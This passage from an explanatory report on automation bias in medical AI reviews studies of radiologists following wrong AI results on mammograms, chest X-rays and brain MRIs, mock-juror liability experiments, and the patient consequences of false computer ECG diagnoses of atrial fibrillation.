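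This design may have favored the heatmaps. AuntMinnieEurope describes changes to the recommendations but not to the heatmaps. If the heatmaps still reflected the model's original output, they would have contradicted the false category and helped the radiologists notice it. When a model makes a mistake of its own, its heatmap is more likely to support the mistake, as with the prostate tool's map and marker. The heatmap session was also always the last of three, so the radiologists had more practice by then.

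The same team tested whether reading the mammogram first protects radiologists from a wrong recommendation. In another 180 cases, the radiologists formed an opinion before seeing the wrong recommendation. In 61 of these cases (33.9%), they changed a correct opinion to match the recommendation, almost as often as they followed a wrong recommendation shown before they had formed an opinion. With only six radiologists, the similarity could be a coincidence, but it suggests that a second read may be a weaker control than it seems.

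Radiologists may change a category after seeing an AI result for reasons other than automation bias. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had changed a category. Their answers were split fairly evenly among three groups: the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, they trusted it more than their own first judgement, or the reason was something else or unclear. The first reason describes the tool working as intended. Experiments that use deliberately wrong suggestions avoid this ambiguity, but they can't show how often a tool helps.

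### From the laboratory to the patient

Experiments like these give the probability for only one branch of the event tree for a wrong category. The analyst still needs the tool's real error rate, the share of errors that cross a boundary, the chance that a second radiologist catches the error, and what happens to the patient afterwards.

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 women whose mammograms show a cancer that calls for a biopsy, the tool suggests a wrong category for 300. For 200 of them, it only confuses categories 4 and 5, both of which call for a biopsy. For the other 100, it suggests a category below the biopsy threshold. If the first radiologist follows 55 of these 100 suggestions, and a second radiologist who hasn't seen them overlooks the cancer in 20% of those 55 cases, 11 women go without a biopsy. If the second radiologist sees the same suggestions and follows them 55% of the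 time, about 30 do.

An analyst who also took the error rate from the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues would get a very different answer. Multiplying the 30% of suggestions that were wrong by the 54.5% for very experienced radiologists gives 1,635 women in 10,000. That figure is so high largely because the researchers chose to make 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong.

Second readers also protect better against suggestions that are too high than against ones that are too low. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the German programme, in which two radiologists read each examination independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague before recalling the woman. Several people therefore have to accept a suggestion that is too high before it leads to a recall, but if both radiologists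 accept one that is too low, nobody discusses the case.

### When the tool marks nothing

Many mammography tools mark suspicious areas and score them instead of suggesting a category. If a tool misses a cancer, the radiologist sees no mark on it. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Automation bias in action*, which reports the experiment that Sánchez reviews. Ten NHS readers with a median of 14 years' experience read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial tool, while cameras tracked their eyes.

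The tool missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set. The readers' median sensitivity for these 14 was 71% without the tool and 39% with it, so a typical reader found about 10 of them alone and five or six with the tool. The median of *c*, the share of the tool's misses that the clinician also misses, therefore rose from 29% to 61%. Each reader saw the same cancers with and without AI, so this comparison gives a better estimate of the harm than one between right and wrong suggestions.

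The cameras recorded a much smaller change. On cancers that the tool had missed, readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points per second with the tool and 0.47 without it. That difference seems too small to explain all the missed cancers. Readers may have looked at some of them and, because the tool had marked nothing, decided they were harmless.

The eye-tracking study *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) suggests that the same habit has a benefit. Radiologists found cancers more accurately with AI, and they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This saves effort when the tool has marked the right place, but a cancer it has missed lies in the part of the breast that gets less attention.

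For healthy women whom the tool had wrongly flagged, the NHS readers' median specificity rose from 21% without the tool to 39% with it. The sensible scepticism of false alarms that Hall (2026) sees in this result, in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, would explain why a false mark did no harm, but not why readers did better with the tool than without it. In an example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the marks on a healthy woman's mammogram had scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the 10 readers had marked something for recall without AI, but only two did with it, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

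If so, the readers became less inclined to recall anyone once they had the tool, which would explain why they missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. It also raises the question of why they recalled so many healthy women in the first place.

### When half the women have cancer

Well under 1% of women in ordinary screening have breast cancer. Jeremy Wolfe used a figure of about 0.4% in an editorial on the 2025 eye-tracking study, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025). Researchers include a much higher proportion of cancers in a test set, because otherwise each radiologist would have to read thousands of mammograms to see enough cancers. In the NHS experiment, two-thirds of the women had cancer.

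Such a high share of cancers makes it reasonable to recall more women. Suppose that a faint shadow is four times as common in women with cancer as in healthy women. If half the women in a set have cancer, a woman with this shadow has an 80% chance of having it. If only 0.4% have cancer, her chance is about 1.6%. A radiologist who has noticed that the set contains many cancers will therefore recall many women whom they would not recall in a clinic with similar images.

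Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, measured the effect using mammograms from 379 women with cancer and 379 healthy women. Radiologists at a Swedish hospital had already read these mammograms in routine screening. For the study, three other radiologists read them in pairs, first without AI and then with it at least six weeks later. Each pair discussed any case that either reader had flagged. The three radiologists were not told how many of the women had cancer.

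| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, without AI | 61% | 98% |
| Test set, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Test set, with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

Without AI, the study radiologists found far more of the cancers than the original radiologists had, but they would have recalled a third of the healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was in the set and lowered their threshold without meaning to. The change of radiologists and the lack of earlier images and patient histories may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

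The researchers had set the AI's threshold to match radiologists in ordinary screening. When the study radiologists saw the AI's results, their performance became closer to the AI's on both measures. They missed 39 cancers that they had found before and found 16 that they had missed, a net loss of 23. They also cleared 71 more healthy women.

Whether the AI did harm therefore depends on the baseline. It lowered readers' sensitivity from 81% to 75%, but sensitivity in the original screening was only 61%. Part of the drop occurred because the AI undid the extra caution that the test set had produced in readers. A similar effect may partly explain the fall from 71% to 39% in the NHS experiment, because those readers probably also started with unusually high sensitivity.

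Radiologists changed 168 readings from positive to negative and only six from negative to positive. In 161 of the 168, they had first given the mammogram a 3 on a five-point scale similar to BI-RADS. They rarely changed a 4 or 5. The AI thus had the most influence on borderline readings, where a small change of opinion can decide whether a woman is recalled or sent home. Of the 168 changes to negative, 111 were for healthy women and 57 were for women with cancer.

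Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In one, radiologists shift towards the tool's threshold, and so miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms, or the reverse. A screening programme might welcome this shift, for example to make its radiologists more consistent. In the other, radiologists rely on the tool too much and make more mistakes of every sort. The effect of the wrong categories that Dratsch and colleagues invented looks more like the second kind, because radiologists also followed suggestions that were too high. If they had simply become more reluctant to recall patients, they would have rejected those suggestions.

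### 105,934 women in Sweden

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists. They excluded 19 women from the analysis. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in *The Lancet*.

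In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the examinations with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of the examinations went to a single radiologist.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening and before the next one is due, or within two years if no other is due. Some of these cancers were visible on the mammogram but missed, while others grew later. An interval cancer is far closer to patient harm than a wrong category in an experiment.

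| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and presents this as 12% fewer missed cancers. This overstates the result, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more and the difference could easily be chance. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did.

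The rise in sensitivity is better supported but needs some interpretation. Sensitivity here means the share of cancers, screen-detected and interval combined, that radiologists found at screening. With AI, they found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so many of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may help, but some might never have harmed the woman. As Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Somewhat reassuringly, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, which are more often overdiagnosed.

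The trial also can't show how often radiologists followed the software's mistakes. For some of the 82 interval cancers, the software may have given the mammogram a low score and the only radiologist who read it may have overlooked a visible tumour. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect radiologists to miss a larger share of cancers when they know a list contains mostly low-risk women, so this hazard remains credible. The result shows only that such misses, if they happened, weren't common enough to cause a large increase in interval cancers.

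### Many small gains and a few large losses

A tool can mislead radiologists badly whenever it is wrong and still help them find more cancers overall, provided it is right often enough. Let *m* again be the share of cancers that the tool misses. Let *g* be the gain in the radiologists' sensitivity on the cancers it flags, and *l* their loss on the cancers it misses. The overall change in sensitivity is then

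(1 − *m*) × *g* − *m* × *l*

Suppose radiologists gain 10 percentage points on cancers the tool flags and lose 30 on those it misses. The table compares a clinic in which the tool misses 10% of cancers with a test set in which it misses 35%, the share in the NHS experiment. The other numbers are invented.

| Per 1,000 cancers | Tool misses 10% | Tool misses 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cancers found because the tool flags them | 90 | 65 |
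| Cancers lost because the tool misses them | 30 | 105 |
| Overall change | +60 | −40 |

The radiologists respond to the tool the same way in both columns. With it, they find 60 more cancers in the clinic and 40 fewer in the test set. With these gains and losses, the tool stops being useful once it misses more than 25% of cancers.

This probably explains much of the contrast between the experiments and the Swedish trial. But the trial compared two ways of organising screening, and the software also determined which women would have a second reader. The software gave scores and marks, which may be less persuasive than the complete BI-RADS category in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Radiologists may also be more careful when a real woman's health depends on the answer.

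Other tools may not do as well as the one in this trial. Pesapane notes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that US hospitals widely adopted an earlier generation of computer-aided detection, but studies of hundreds of thousands of women later failed to show the expected benefit. More recent trials of AI are favourable on the whole but hard to combine. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools MASAI with a Swedish trial in which AI replaced one of two radiologists and a Korean study in which it assisted a single radiologist. The pooled detection rate is 13% higher with AI, with a confidence interval from 17% lower to 55% higher, but the review advises against using this figure because the trials addressed different questions.

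The balance can also change after a hospital installs a tool. Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna whose editorial Hall quotes, warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good tool may overlook a change in its performance after an update to the AI or the mammography machine. She recommends regular tests on a separate set of mammograms that represents the hospital's patients. If an update raised the miss rate in the example from 10% to 30% and the radiologists behaved as before, they would find 20 fewer cancers per 1,000 with the tool than without it.

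## False alarms and misses on chest X-rays and brain scans

A wrong AI suggestion on a mammogram can lead a radiologist to recall a healthy woman or to send home one with cancer. Software that reads chest X-rays and brain scans can also raise a false alarm or miss an abnormality. Radiologists follow one of these errors more often than the other, and each puts the patient at a different kind of risk.

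### Ninety chest X-rays, read four times

Lung cancer is easy to miss on a chest X-ray because structures of different densities overlap, according to *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation*. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested how wrong AI results affect radiologists' readings. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart. Half the patients had lung cancer. For each patient, the radiologists decided whether to recommend a follow-up CT, a more detailed scan.

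In the first session, the radiologists worked without AI. In the other three, each image came with the result "Normal" or "Abnormal", supposedly from an AI program but actually chosen by one of the researchers. Of these results, 78 were right, 8 were false positives and 4 were false negatives. The results were the same in all three sessions, but the instructions changed. In one session, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI results would stay on file, and in another that they would not. In the last session, the results stayed on file and a box marked the suspicious area on every image labelled abnormal.

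| Session | Cancers missed, where the AI result was wrongly "Normal" | Unneeded CTs, where the AI result was wrongly "Abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI result shown | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The figures cover five radiologists. Bernstein and colleagues excluded the sixth, who had suspected that the experiment was about the readers' own behaviour.

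Without AI, the radiologists almost always spotted the four cancers, so the false "Normal" made them miss tumours that they could recognise on their own. The false alarms are harder to interpret, because the radiologists would have sent about half of those patients for a CT anyway. The false "Abnormal" therefore accounts for only 35 percentage points of the 86% sent for a CT.

That rise is close to the 30-point rise in missed cancers, but far fewer readings would have been correct without the AI error in the false-alarm cases. Assuming a wrong AI result never led a radiologist to correct a mistake, the false "Normal" turned about 31% of otherwise correct readings into misses, and the false "Abnormal" turned about 71% into false alarms.

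All these numbers are rough, because five radiologists reading four cancers produce only 20 readings per session. The 95% confidence interval for the 33.0% runs from 21.5% to 46.9%.

Deleting the AI result reduced unneeded CTs from 86.0% to 80.5%. The difference was statistically significant but amounts to about two readings out of 40. Missed cancers fell by about one reading in 20, which could easily be due to chance.

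The box had a clear effect only on missed cancers, even though the program drew no box on the cancers it had called normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved the radiologists effort on other images and left them more attention for these cancers. However, the radiologists always used the boxes in the last session, their fourth reading of the images, so practice may explain the improvement just as well.

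The researchers also think that wrong results would mislead radiologists more in a clinic, because they had deliberately picked images that radiologists were likely to read correctly. The effect could be larger or smaller, though. Radiologists may be easier to sway on the faint tumours that a real tool tends to miss, but they would also overlook more of those tumours without AI, which leaves fewer correct readings for a wrong result to change.

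### Compliance and reliance

Psychologists who study automated warnings use "compliance" for acting on a warning and "reliance" for taking the absence of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* recommends both terms because they describe observable behaviour, without assumptions about how much the person trusts the machine.

A radiologist should comply with the tool's flags more readily if most of them are right, and rely more on the absence of a flag if most unflagged images are normal. Compliance and reliance aren't fully independent in practice, because experiments with other warning systems have found that frequent false alarms can also make people less willing to rely on the absence of an alarm.

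A safety team that uses one error rate for both false alarms and misses will misjudge each of them. Pooling the 12 wrong results in the chest X-ray experiment gives an error rate of 68% when the AI result stayed on file. But the researchers chose to include two false positives for every false negative, and the mix in a clinic is very different.

Suppose a hospital X-rays the chests of 10,000 patients, 1% of whom have lung cancer. Bernstein and colleagues cite a review in which AI tools had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89% for abnormalities on chest X-rays. A tool with this accuracy would fail to flag 13 of the 100 cancers and raise 1,089 false alarms. The table applies the experiment's error rates to these patients.

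| | Missed cancers | Unneeded CTs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI results | 13 | 1,089 |
| Radiologists' errors on these images without AI | 0.4 | 560 |
| Their errors with the AI result kept on file | 4.3 | 937 |
| Their errors if the pooled 68% applied to both | 8.9 | 744 |

The pooled figure doubles the number of missed cancers and leaves out about a fifth of the unneeded CTs. These figures don't predict results in a real hospital. As in the mammography test sets, the high share of cancers probably inflated the number of unneeded CTs. The table also leaves out patients helped by the tool's correct results.

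### False marks on brain arteries

An aneurysm is a bulge in the wall of an artery. If one in the brain bursts, the bleeding can kill or disable the patient. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read MRI scans of the brain arteries of 20 patients. They read each scan twice, about 45 days apart, once with a commercial AI tool and once without.

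The AI tool itself made the errors in this experiment. Ten scans each had a false mark on normal anatomy, such as a loop in an artery, and the other ten had only correct marks. The researchers first showed the radiologists five examples of correct marks to build their trust in the tool, and told them to look at the AI's marks before the original images.

The radiologists rated each artery on a four-point scale, where the lowest rating, "unremarkable", meant there was certainly no aneurysm. Inexperienced readers gave this rating to 63.3% of the falsely marked spots without AI and to only 23.3% with it. Among moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, a difference that may be due to chance. Among very experienced readers, it was 63.3% with and without AI.

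They also recommended what to do next. The choices were no follow-up, another MRI, or digital subtraction angiography, in which a doctor threads a catheter into the arteries and injects dye. Each group made 30 readings of false marks under each condition:

| Experience | MRIs recommended without AI | MRIs recommended with AI | Catheter procedures without AI | Catheter procedures with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
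| Inexperienced | 9 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderately experienced | 7 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Very experienced | 8 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

False marks therefore led to extra scans, mostly from the inexperienced readers, but not to more catheter procedures. An unneeded procedure is still a credible consequence, because an unclear second MRI could lead to one. Each group had only three radiologists, so one person's habits could explain much of the difference between the groups.

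The tool misled inexperienced readers most, but it also helped them most. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without AI and all of them with it. The set contained 12 aneurysms, so the three readers together made about 11 additional correct findings. False marks led to 12 additional MRIs, which looks like a good trade-off for those findings.

The tradeoff looks worse in a clinic, where most people have no aneurysm. Kim and colleagues assume that 2% do, and that the tool has a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5%. Among 1,000 people, it would then flag 18 of the 20 with an aneurysm and 162 of the 980 without, so one flag in ten would be correct. (The paper gives 11.3%, or one in nine, but this seems to be true flags divided by false flags rather than by all flags.) If inexperienced readers responded as they did in the experiment, they would find five or six more aneurysms and recommend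 about 65 more MRIs. That is nearly 12 unneeded MRIs for each additional aneurysm found, compared with about one in the experiment.

The experiment included no aneurysms the tool had missed, so it gives no estimate of reliance. The readers' comments suggest reliance could be high, because many assumed the maker had tuned the software for sensitivity and showed little concern about misses. But published sensitivities for such tools range from 67% to 100%, and at 67% a tool would miss six or seven of the 20 aneurysms.

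### Following each error to the patient

A false alarm on a chest X-ray may lead to a CT, some anxious days and perhaps a biopsy. A missed tumour may grow and spread before anyone treats it. A false alarm for an aneurysm can lead to another MRI or, less often, a catheter procedure with its own risks. A missed aneurysm may burst or may never cause trouble.

A false alarm can be at least as harmful as a miss. AJMC (2026) describes a fictional malpractice case in which a radiologist misses bleeding in the brain on the CT of a patient with a suspected stroke. Doctors give the patient a clot-dissolving drug, which worsens the bleeding and leaves him with irreversible injury. A miss can thus lead doctors to give a harmful treatment as well as delay a useful one. Similarly, a false alarm for bleeding could lead them to withhold the drug from a patient whose stroke was caused by a clot.

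A single hazard log entry for "wrong output" hides these differences, as does one for "wrong category" in mammography. For the aneurysm tool, a team using the worst-credible rule could record about 164 potentially fatal errors per 1,000 people, although 162 are false alarms. Under the most-likely rule, the entry would not reflect the two missed aneurysms.

The single entry can also hide a change for the worse. Suppose the maker raises the tool's threshold for flagging an aneurysm, so that false alarms fall from 162 to 80 and misses rise from two to four. The log would show an improvement because the total number of errors has nearly halved, even though twice as many aneurysms now go unflagged. The change may still be reasonable, since *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* notes that the value of such tools depends partly on how often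 false alarms disrupt the work. But the team can only judge it if false alarms and misses have separate entries, each with its own severity and estimate of how often radiologists follow the error.

### How jurors see a radiologist who overrules the AI

Compliance may also depend on what happens to doctors who disagree with the tool. Two radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said they would feel obliged to follow up a flag for legal reasons, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm.

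Michael Bernstein, who led the chest X-ray study, has since tested with colleagues whether such fears are justified. In their experiment, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented cases, one about a missed brain bleed and one about a missed lung cancer. *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) reports that in the brain bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient when they read nothing about AI, and 50% did when an AI tool had also missed the bleed. When the tool had found what the radiologist missed, the share was 72.9% in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026).

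Bettelheim reports that jurors returned fewer verdicts against the radiologist when they knew how often the AI was wrong. When the tool had also missed the bleed and jurors learned its false omission rate, the share of its negative results that are wrong, only a third sided with the patient. Such information could matter a great deal for a tool like the aneurysm software, because nine in ten of its flags would be false and a jury sees only the one that turned out to be right.

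In a second experiment by the same group, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, 282 mock jurors read about a brain bleed that the AI flagged and the radiologist missed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it. In the other, he read it both before and after seeing the AI result. Nearly 75% of jurors found a breach of the duty of care after the single reading, against 53% after the double reading, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Its description of jurors as "almost 50% more likely" to side against the single reader slightly overstates the difference, since 75 is about 40% more than 53. If the two groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 11 to 33 percentage points.

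The experiment did not examine the jurors' reasons. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine. That explanation fits this case poorly, because the radiologist had overruled the machine. Jurors may have thought that someone who rejects a warning should have looked harder first.

A double reading may not prevent the error, even if it impresses jurors. In the Milan mammography experiment, forming an opinion first gave radiologists little protection against automation bias, although Bernstein and colleagues expect double reading to reduce it. The mock jurors also considered only a correct AI flag, so the result is little evidence of how they would judge a double reading when the AI had missed the bleed too.

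### The pressure to agree

A radiologist who overrules a correct AI flag may have to explain to a jury why he ignored it, while ordering an unneeded scan because of a false one seldom ends in court. Following up every flag is therefore safer for the radiologist, even when he is fairly sure that the AI is wrong. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that for radiologists who disagree with AI "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high", and that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of further tests.

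The pressure to agree with the AI is weaker when it finds nothing, because a radiologist who orders a CT anyway runs little legal risk. Fear of lawsuits should therefore increase unneeded scans more than missed cancers. The chest X-ray experiment partly fits this, since keeping the AI result on file clearly increased only the unneeded CTs. But the effect was small, and the participants knew that nobody could sue them.

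Jurors favor doctors who follow AI advice only in some cases. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked American and German adults and German physicians to judge a doctor whose patient had come to harm after chemotherapy. When the AI recommended the standard dose, all three groups thought rejecting its advice was less reasonable than accepting it. Among Americans, rejecting the advice received an average rating of 4.74 on a seven-point scale, and accepting it received 5.45. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, accepting and rejecting its advice were rated about equally. Choosing a chemotherapy dose differs from reading a scan, but many people would probably regard a follow-up scan after an abnormal result as standard care, and the study found that rejecting AI advice to give standard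 care counted against the doctor.

The American Medical Association adopted a policy on 9 November 2026 that calls for legal protection for physicians who decline to follow an AI recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The association also wants vendors to be liable for harm from defective tools. In Britain, the Medical Protection Society, which represents doctors accused of malpractice, warns that courts can hold a doctor fully liable for harm that begins with an AI error, such as a lung tumour missed on an X-ray, according to Arab48's *بريطانيا* (2026). The society wants the government to treat AI systems as products under consumer protection law, so that their makers share the liability.

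A hospital can act sooner, but its options have drawbacks. Double reading takes more of the radiologist's time, as Bernstein acknowledges in an interview with AJMC. Deleting the AI results might make it easier for radiologists to disagree with false alarms, but the hospital could then no longer compare those results with the radiologists' reports to estimate compliance and reliance among its own staff. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions instead keep the AI's findings permanently on the images.

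## A computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, followed to the patient

The experiments with chest X-rays and brain scans end when the radiologist recommends a follow-up. Studies of electrocardiogram software, which hospitals have used for decades, go further. Several teams have searched patients' records for the tests and drugs that followed a false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation by the software.

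### A diagnosis printed on the tracing

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a line. In a normal rhythm, the atria, the heart's upper chambers, produce a small bump called the P wave before each heartbeat. In atrial fibrillation, the electrical activity of the atria becomes rapid and chaotic and they stop contracting together, according to *Comparative effectiveness and safety of vernakalant, flecainide, and amiodarone for atrial fibrillation*. The P waves disappear from the line, and the heart beats at irregular intervals.

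Doctors treat atrial fibrillation with anticoagulants (blood thinners) because clots can form in the atria and block an artery in the brain. Atrial fibrillation makes a stroke about five times as likely, and anticoagulants reduce the risk by nearly 66%, according to *Clinical impact of inappropriate DOAC dosing in atrial fibrillation*. But the drugs can also cause major bleeding. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) cites rates of 2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds per 100 patients treated for a year. A patient treated because of a false diagnosis takes on this risk without the lower risk of stroke that a patient with atrial fibrillation gets in return.

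Computers began interpreting ECGs in the 1950s, and portable ECG machines now do it at the bedside. Smulyan (2018), in *The Computerized ECG*, reports more than 100 million computer interpretations a year in the US and says the software saves doctors time and gets most normal ECGs right. The machine prints its diagnosis on the tracing, so the doctor's reading is a concurrent read unless the doctor deliberately ignores the diagnosis at first.

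Lindow and colleagues knew of no detailed published account of how these programs recognise atrial fibrillation. They think the software looks for missing P waves and irregular beats, which would explain its usual mistakes. Extra heartbeats make a normal rhythm irregular, and a patient's movements can obscure the P waves.

*Atrial fibrillation?*, a post on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, describes a patient in their sixties with lung disease and heart failure who arrived with chest pain and shortness of breath. The machine printed "atrial fibrillation", and the doctor who checked the ECG agreed. But some P waves were visible, and the rhythm was irregular because of early beats from several places in the atria. Ken Grauer, one of the blog's editors, comments that the abnormal rhythm would probably go away if doctors improved the patient's lung function. The false diagnosis could therefore have harmed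 the patient in two ways, by leading to an unneeded drug and by distracting doctors from the lungs.

### What happened to 382 patients

In *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004) collected 2,298 ECGs that a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation, from 1,085 patients. They reread the ECGs and found that 442 of the labels (19%) were wrong. These errors affected 382 patients (35%), whose medical records they then searched for consequences.

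In 92 of the 382 patients (24%), the doctor who ordered the ECG failed to correct the diagnosis. Ninety patients (24%) then had unneeded further tests, and 39 (10%) received inappropriate treatment, including anticoagulants and drugs to control the heart's rhythm. In 43 patients (11%), the error led to a final diagnosis of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, the form that comes and goes.

All these percentages are shares of the 382, but the last three groups overlap. They add up to 172 patients, or 45%, although the doctors left only 92 diagnoses uncorrected. A safety team that added up the three consequences in its hazard log would count nearly twice as many patients as were affected.

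An event tree needs branches that exclude each other. The counts allow one such division, by whether the patient received an inappropriate drug:

| What followed the wrong diagnosis | Patients | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor corrected it | 290 | 0.76 |
| The doctor did not correct it, but the patient got no inappropriate drug | 53 | 0.14 |
| The doctor did not correct it, and the patient got an inappropriate drug | 39 | 0.10 |

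The 290 and the 53 come from subtraction, assuming that everyone who got a drug or a test was among the 92. Only two of the 92 had no unneeded test, so at least 51 of the 53 patients in the middle row and at least 37 of the 39 in the bottom row had one. The lasting diagnoses do not fit into the tree because anywhere from none to all of the 39 patients who received drugs may also have kept the diagnosis.

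P1 also has to be per patient. Multiplying 0.35 by 0.10 gives about 3.6%, the share of all 1,085 patients who received an inappropriate drug. Using the 19% error rate per ECG instead would give about 1.9%, roughly half the true figure.

### From the drug to the bleed

Bogun and colleagues counted tests, drugs and diagnoses, but their abstract gives no number for bleeding or any other injury, so the tree stops one branch before the most serious harm. At the bleeding rates that Lindow and colleagues cite, roughly one or two of the 39 patients would have had a major bleed if all of them had taken an anticoagulant for a year. This probably overstates the harm, because some may have received only drugs for their heart rhythm, and some patients would bleed even without treatment.

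The lasting diagnosis may be the most dangerous of the three consequences if it keeps a patient on anticoagulants, even though an entry in a medical record doesn't itself injure anyone. At the cited rates, someone who takes anticoagulants for ten years has a 25% to 35% chance of at least one major bleed. The diagnosis is also hard to disprove. Paroxysmal atrial fibrillation comes and goes, so a normal rhythm on a later ECG doesn't rule it out.

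The study also began with ECGs that the computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation, so it could not count the cases that the software missed. Patients whose atrial fibrillation is missed may go without a drug that would have prevented a stroke. *Erroneous computer electrocardiogram interpretation of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2012) reports slightly more misses than false diagnoses, 119 against 98 among 10,279 ECGs. Doctors or a repeat ECG corrected all but 17 of these errors. Some patients had inappropriate tests or treatment, but none suffered serious consequences.

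### Fewer errors, fewer corrections

Lindow and colleagues repeated the count in primary care. They collected every ECG recorded at 31 Swedish health centres in the first half of 2016 that a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, and used only the first for each patient. Atrial flutter is a related rhythm that doctors treat with anticoagulants in the same way.

| | Hospital (Bogun and colleagues) | Primary care (Lindow and colleagues) |
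|---|---|---|
| Patients with the computer diagnosis | 1,085 | 988 |
| ECGs with a wrong diagnosis | 19% | 9% |
| Patients with a wrong diagnosis | 382 | 89 |
| Wrong diagnoses that doctors left uncorrected | 92 of 382 (24%) | 36 of 77 (47%) |
| Patients given inappropriate drugs | 39 | 12 (anticoagulants only) |

The Swedish software was wrong about half as often per ECG, but the doctors there left twice the share of its errors uncorrected. The records showed the doctor's own reading for only 77 of the 89 patients. For every 1,000 patients with the computer diagnosis, about 12 in Sweden started an unneeded anticoagulant, while 36 at the hospital received an inappropriate drug of either kind. The software's accuracy therefore seems to have mattered more than the doctors' vigilance, although the two studies selected ECGs differently.

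The Swedish study also shows how much P1 depends on whom the analyst counts. The 89 errors were 9% of the computer's diagnoses but affected only about seven in every 1,000 people who had an ECG. Most of these people had no obvious reason to suspect a rhythm problem. About half had come for a routine visit, and only 3% had palpitations.

Lindow and colleagues found no major bleeding in the records of the 12 patients who started anticoagulants by mistake, but this is weak reassurance. At the cited rates, we would expect at most about 0.5 major bleeds in 12 people over a year, so the most likely result was none. The data are also compatible with a bleeding risk as high as 22%.

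In nine cases the doctor at the health centre asked a cardiologist, who recognised the error every time. All Swedish patients who start anticoagulants go to a special clinic, and five of the 12 eventually received a correct diagnosis there or at another follow-up. Lindow and colleagues suggest that experts at the clinic should reread every patient's ECG. This would add a risk control between the wrong diagnosis and years of treatment without requiring every family doctor to become an expert. It wouldn't help patients whose atrial fibrillation the computer missed, because they would never reach the clinic.

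### What the doctor would have done without the computer

An event tree built from records shows what happened after the computer's error, but not how much of it the error caused, because a doctor might have misread some of the same ECGs without the computer.

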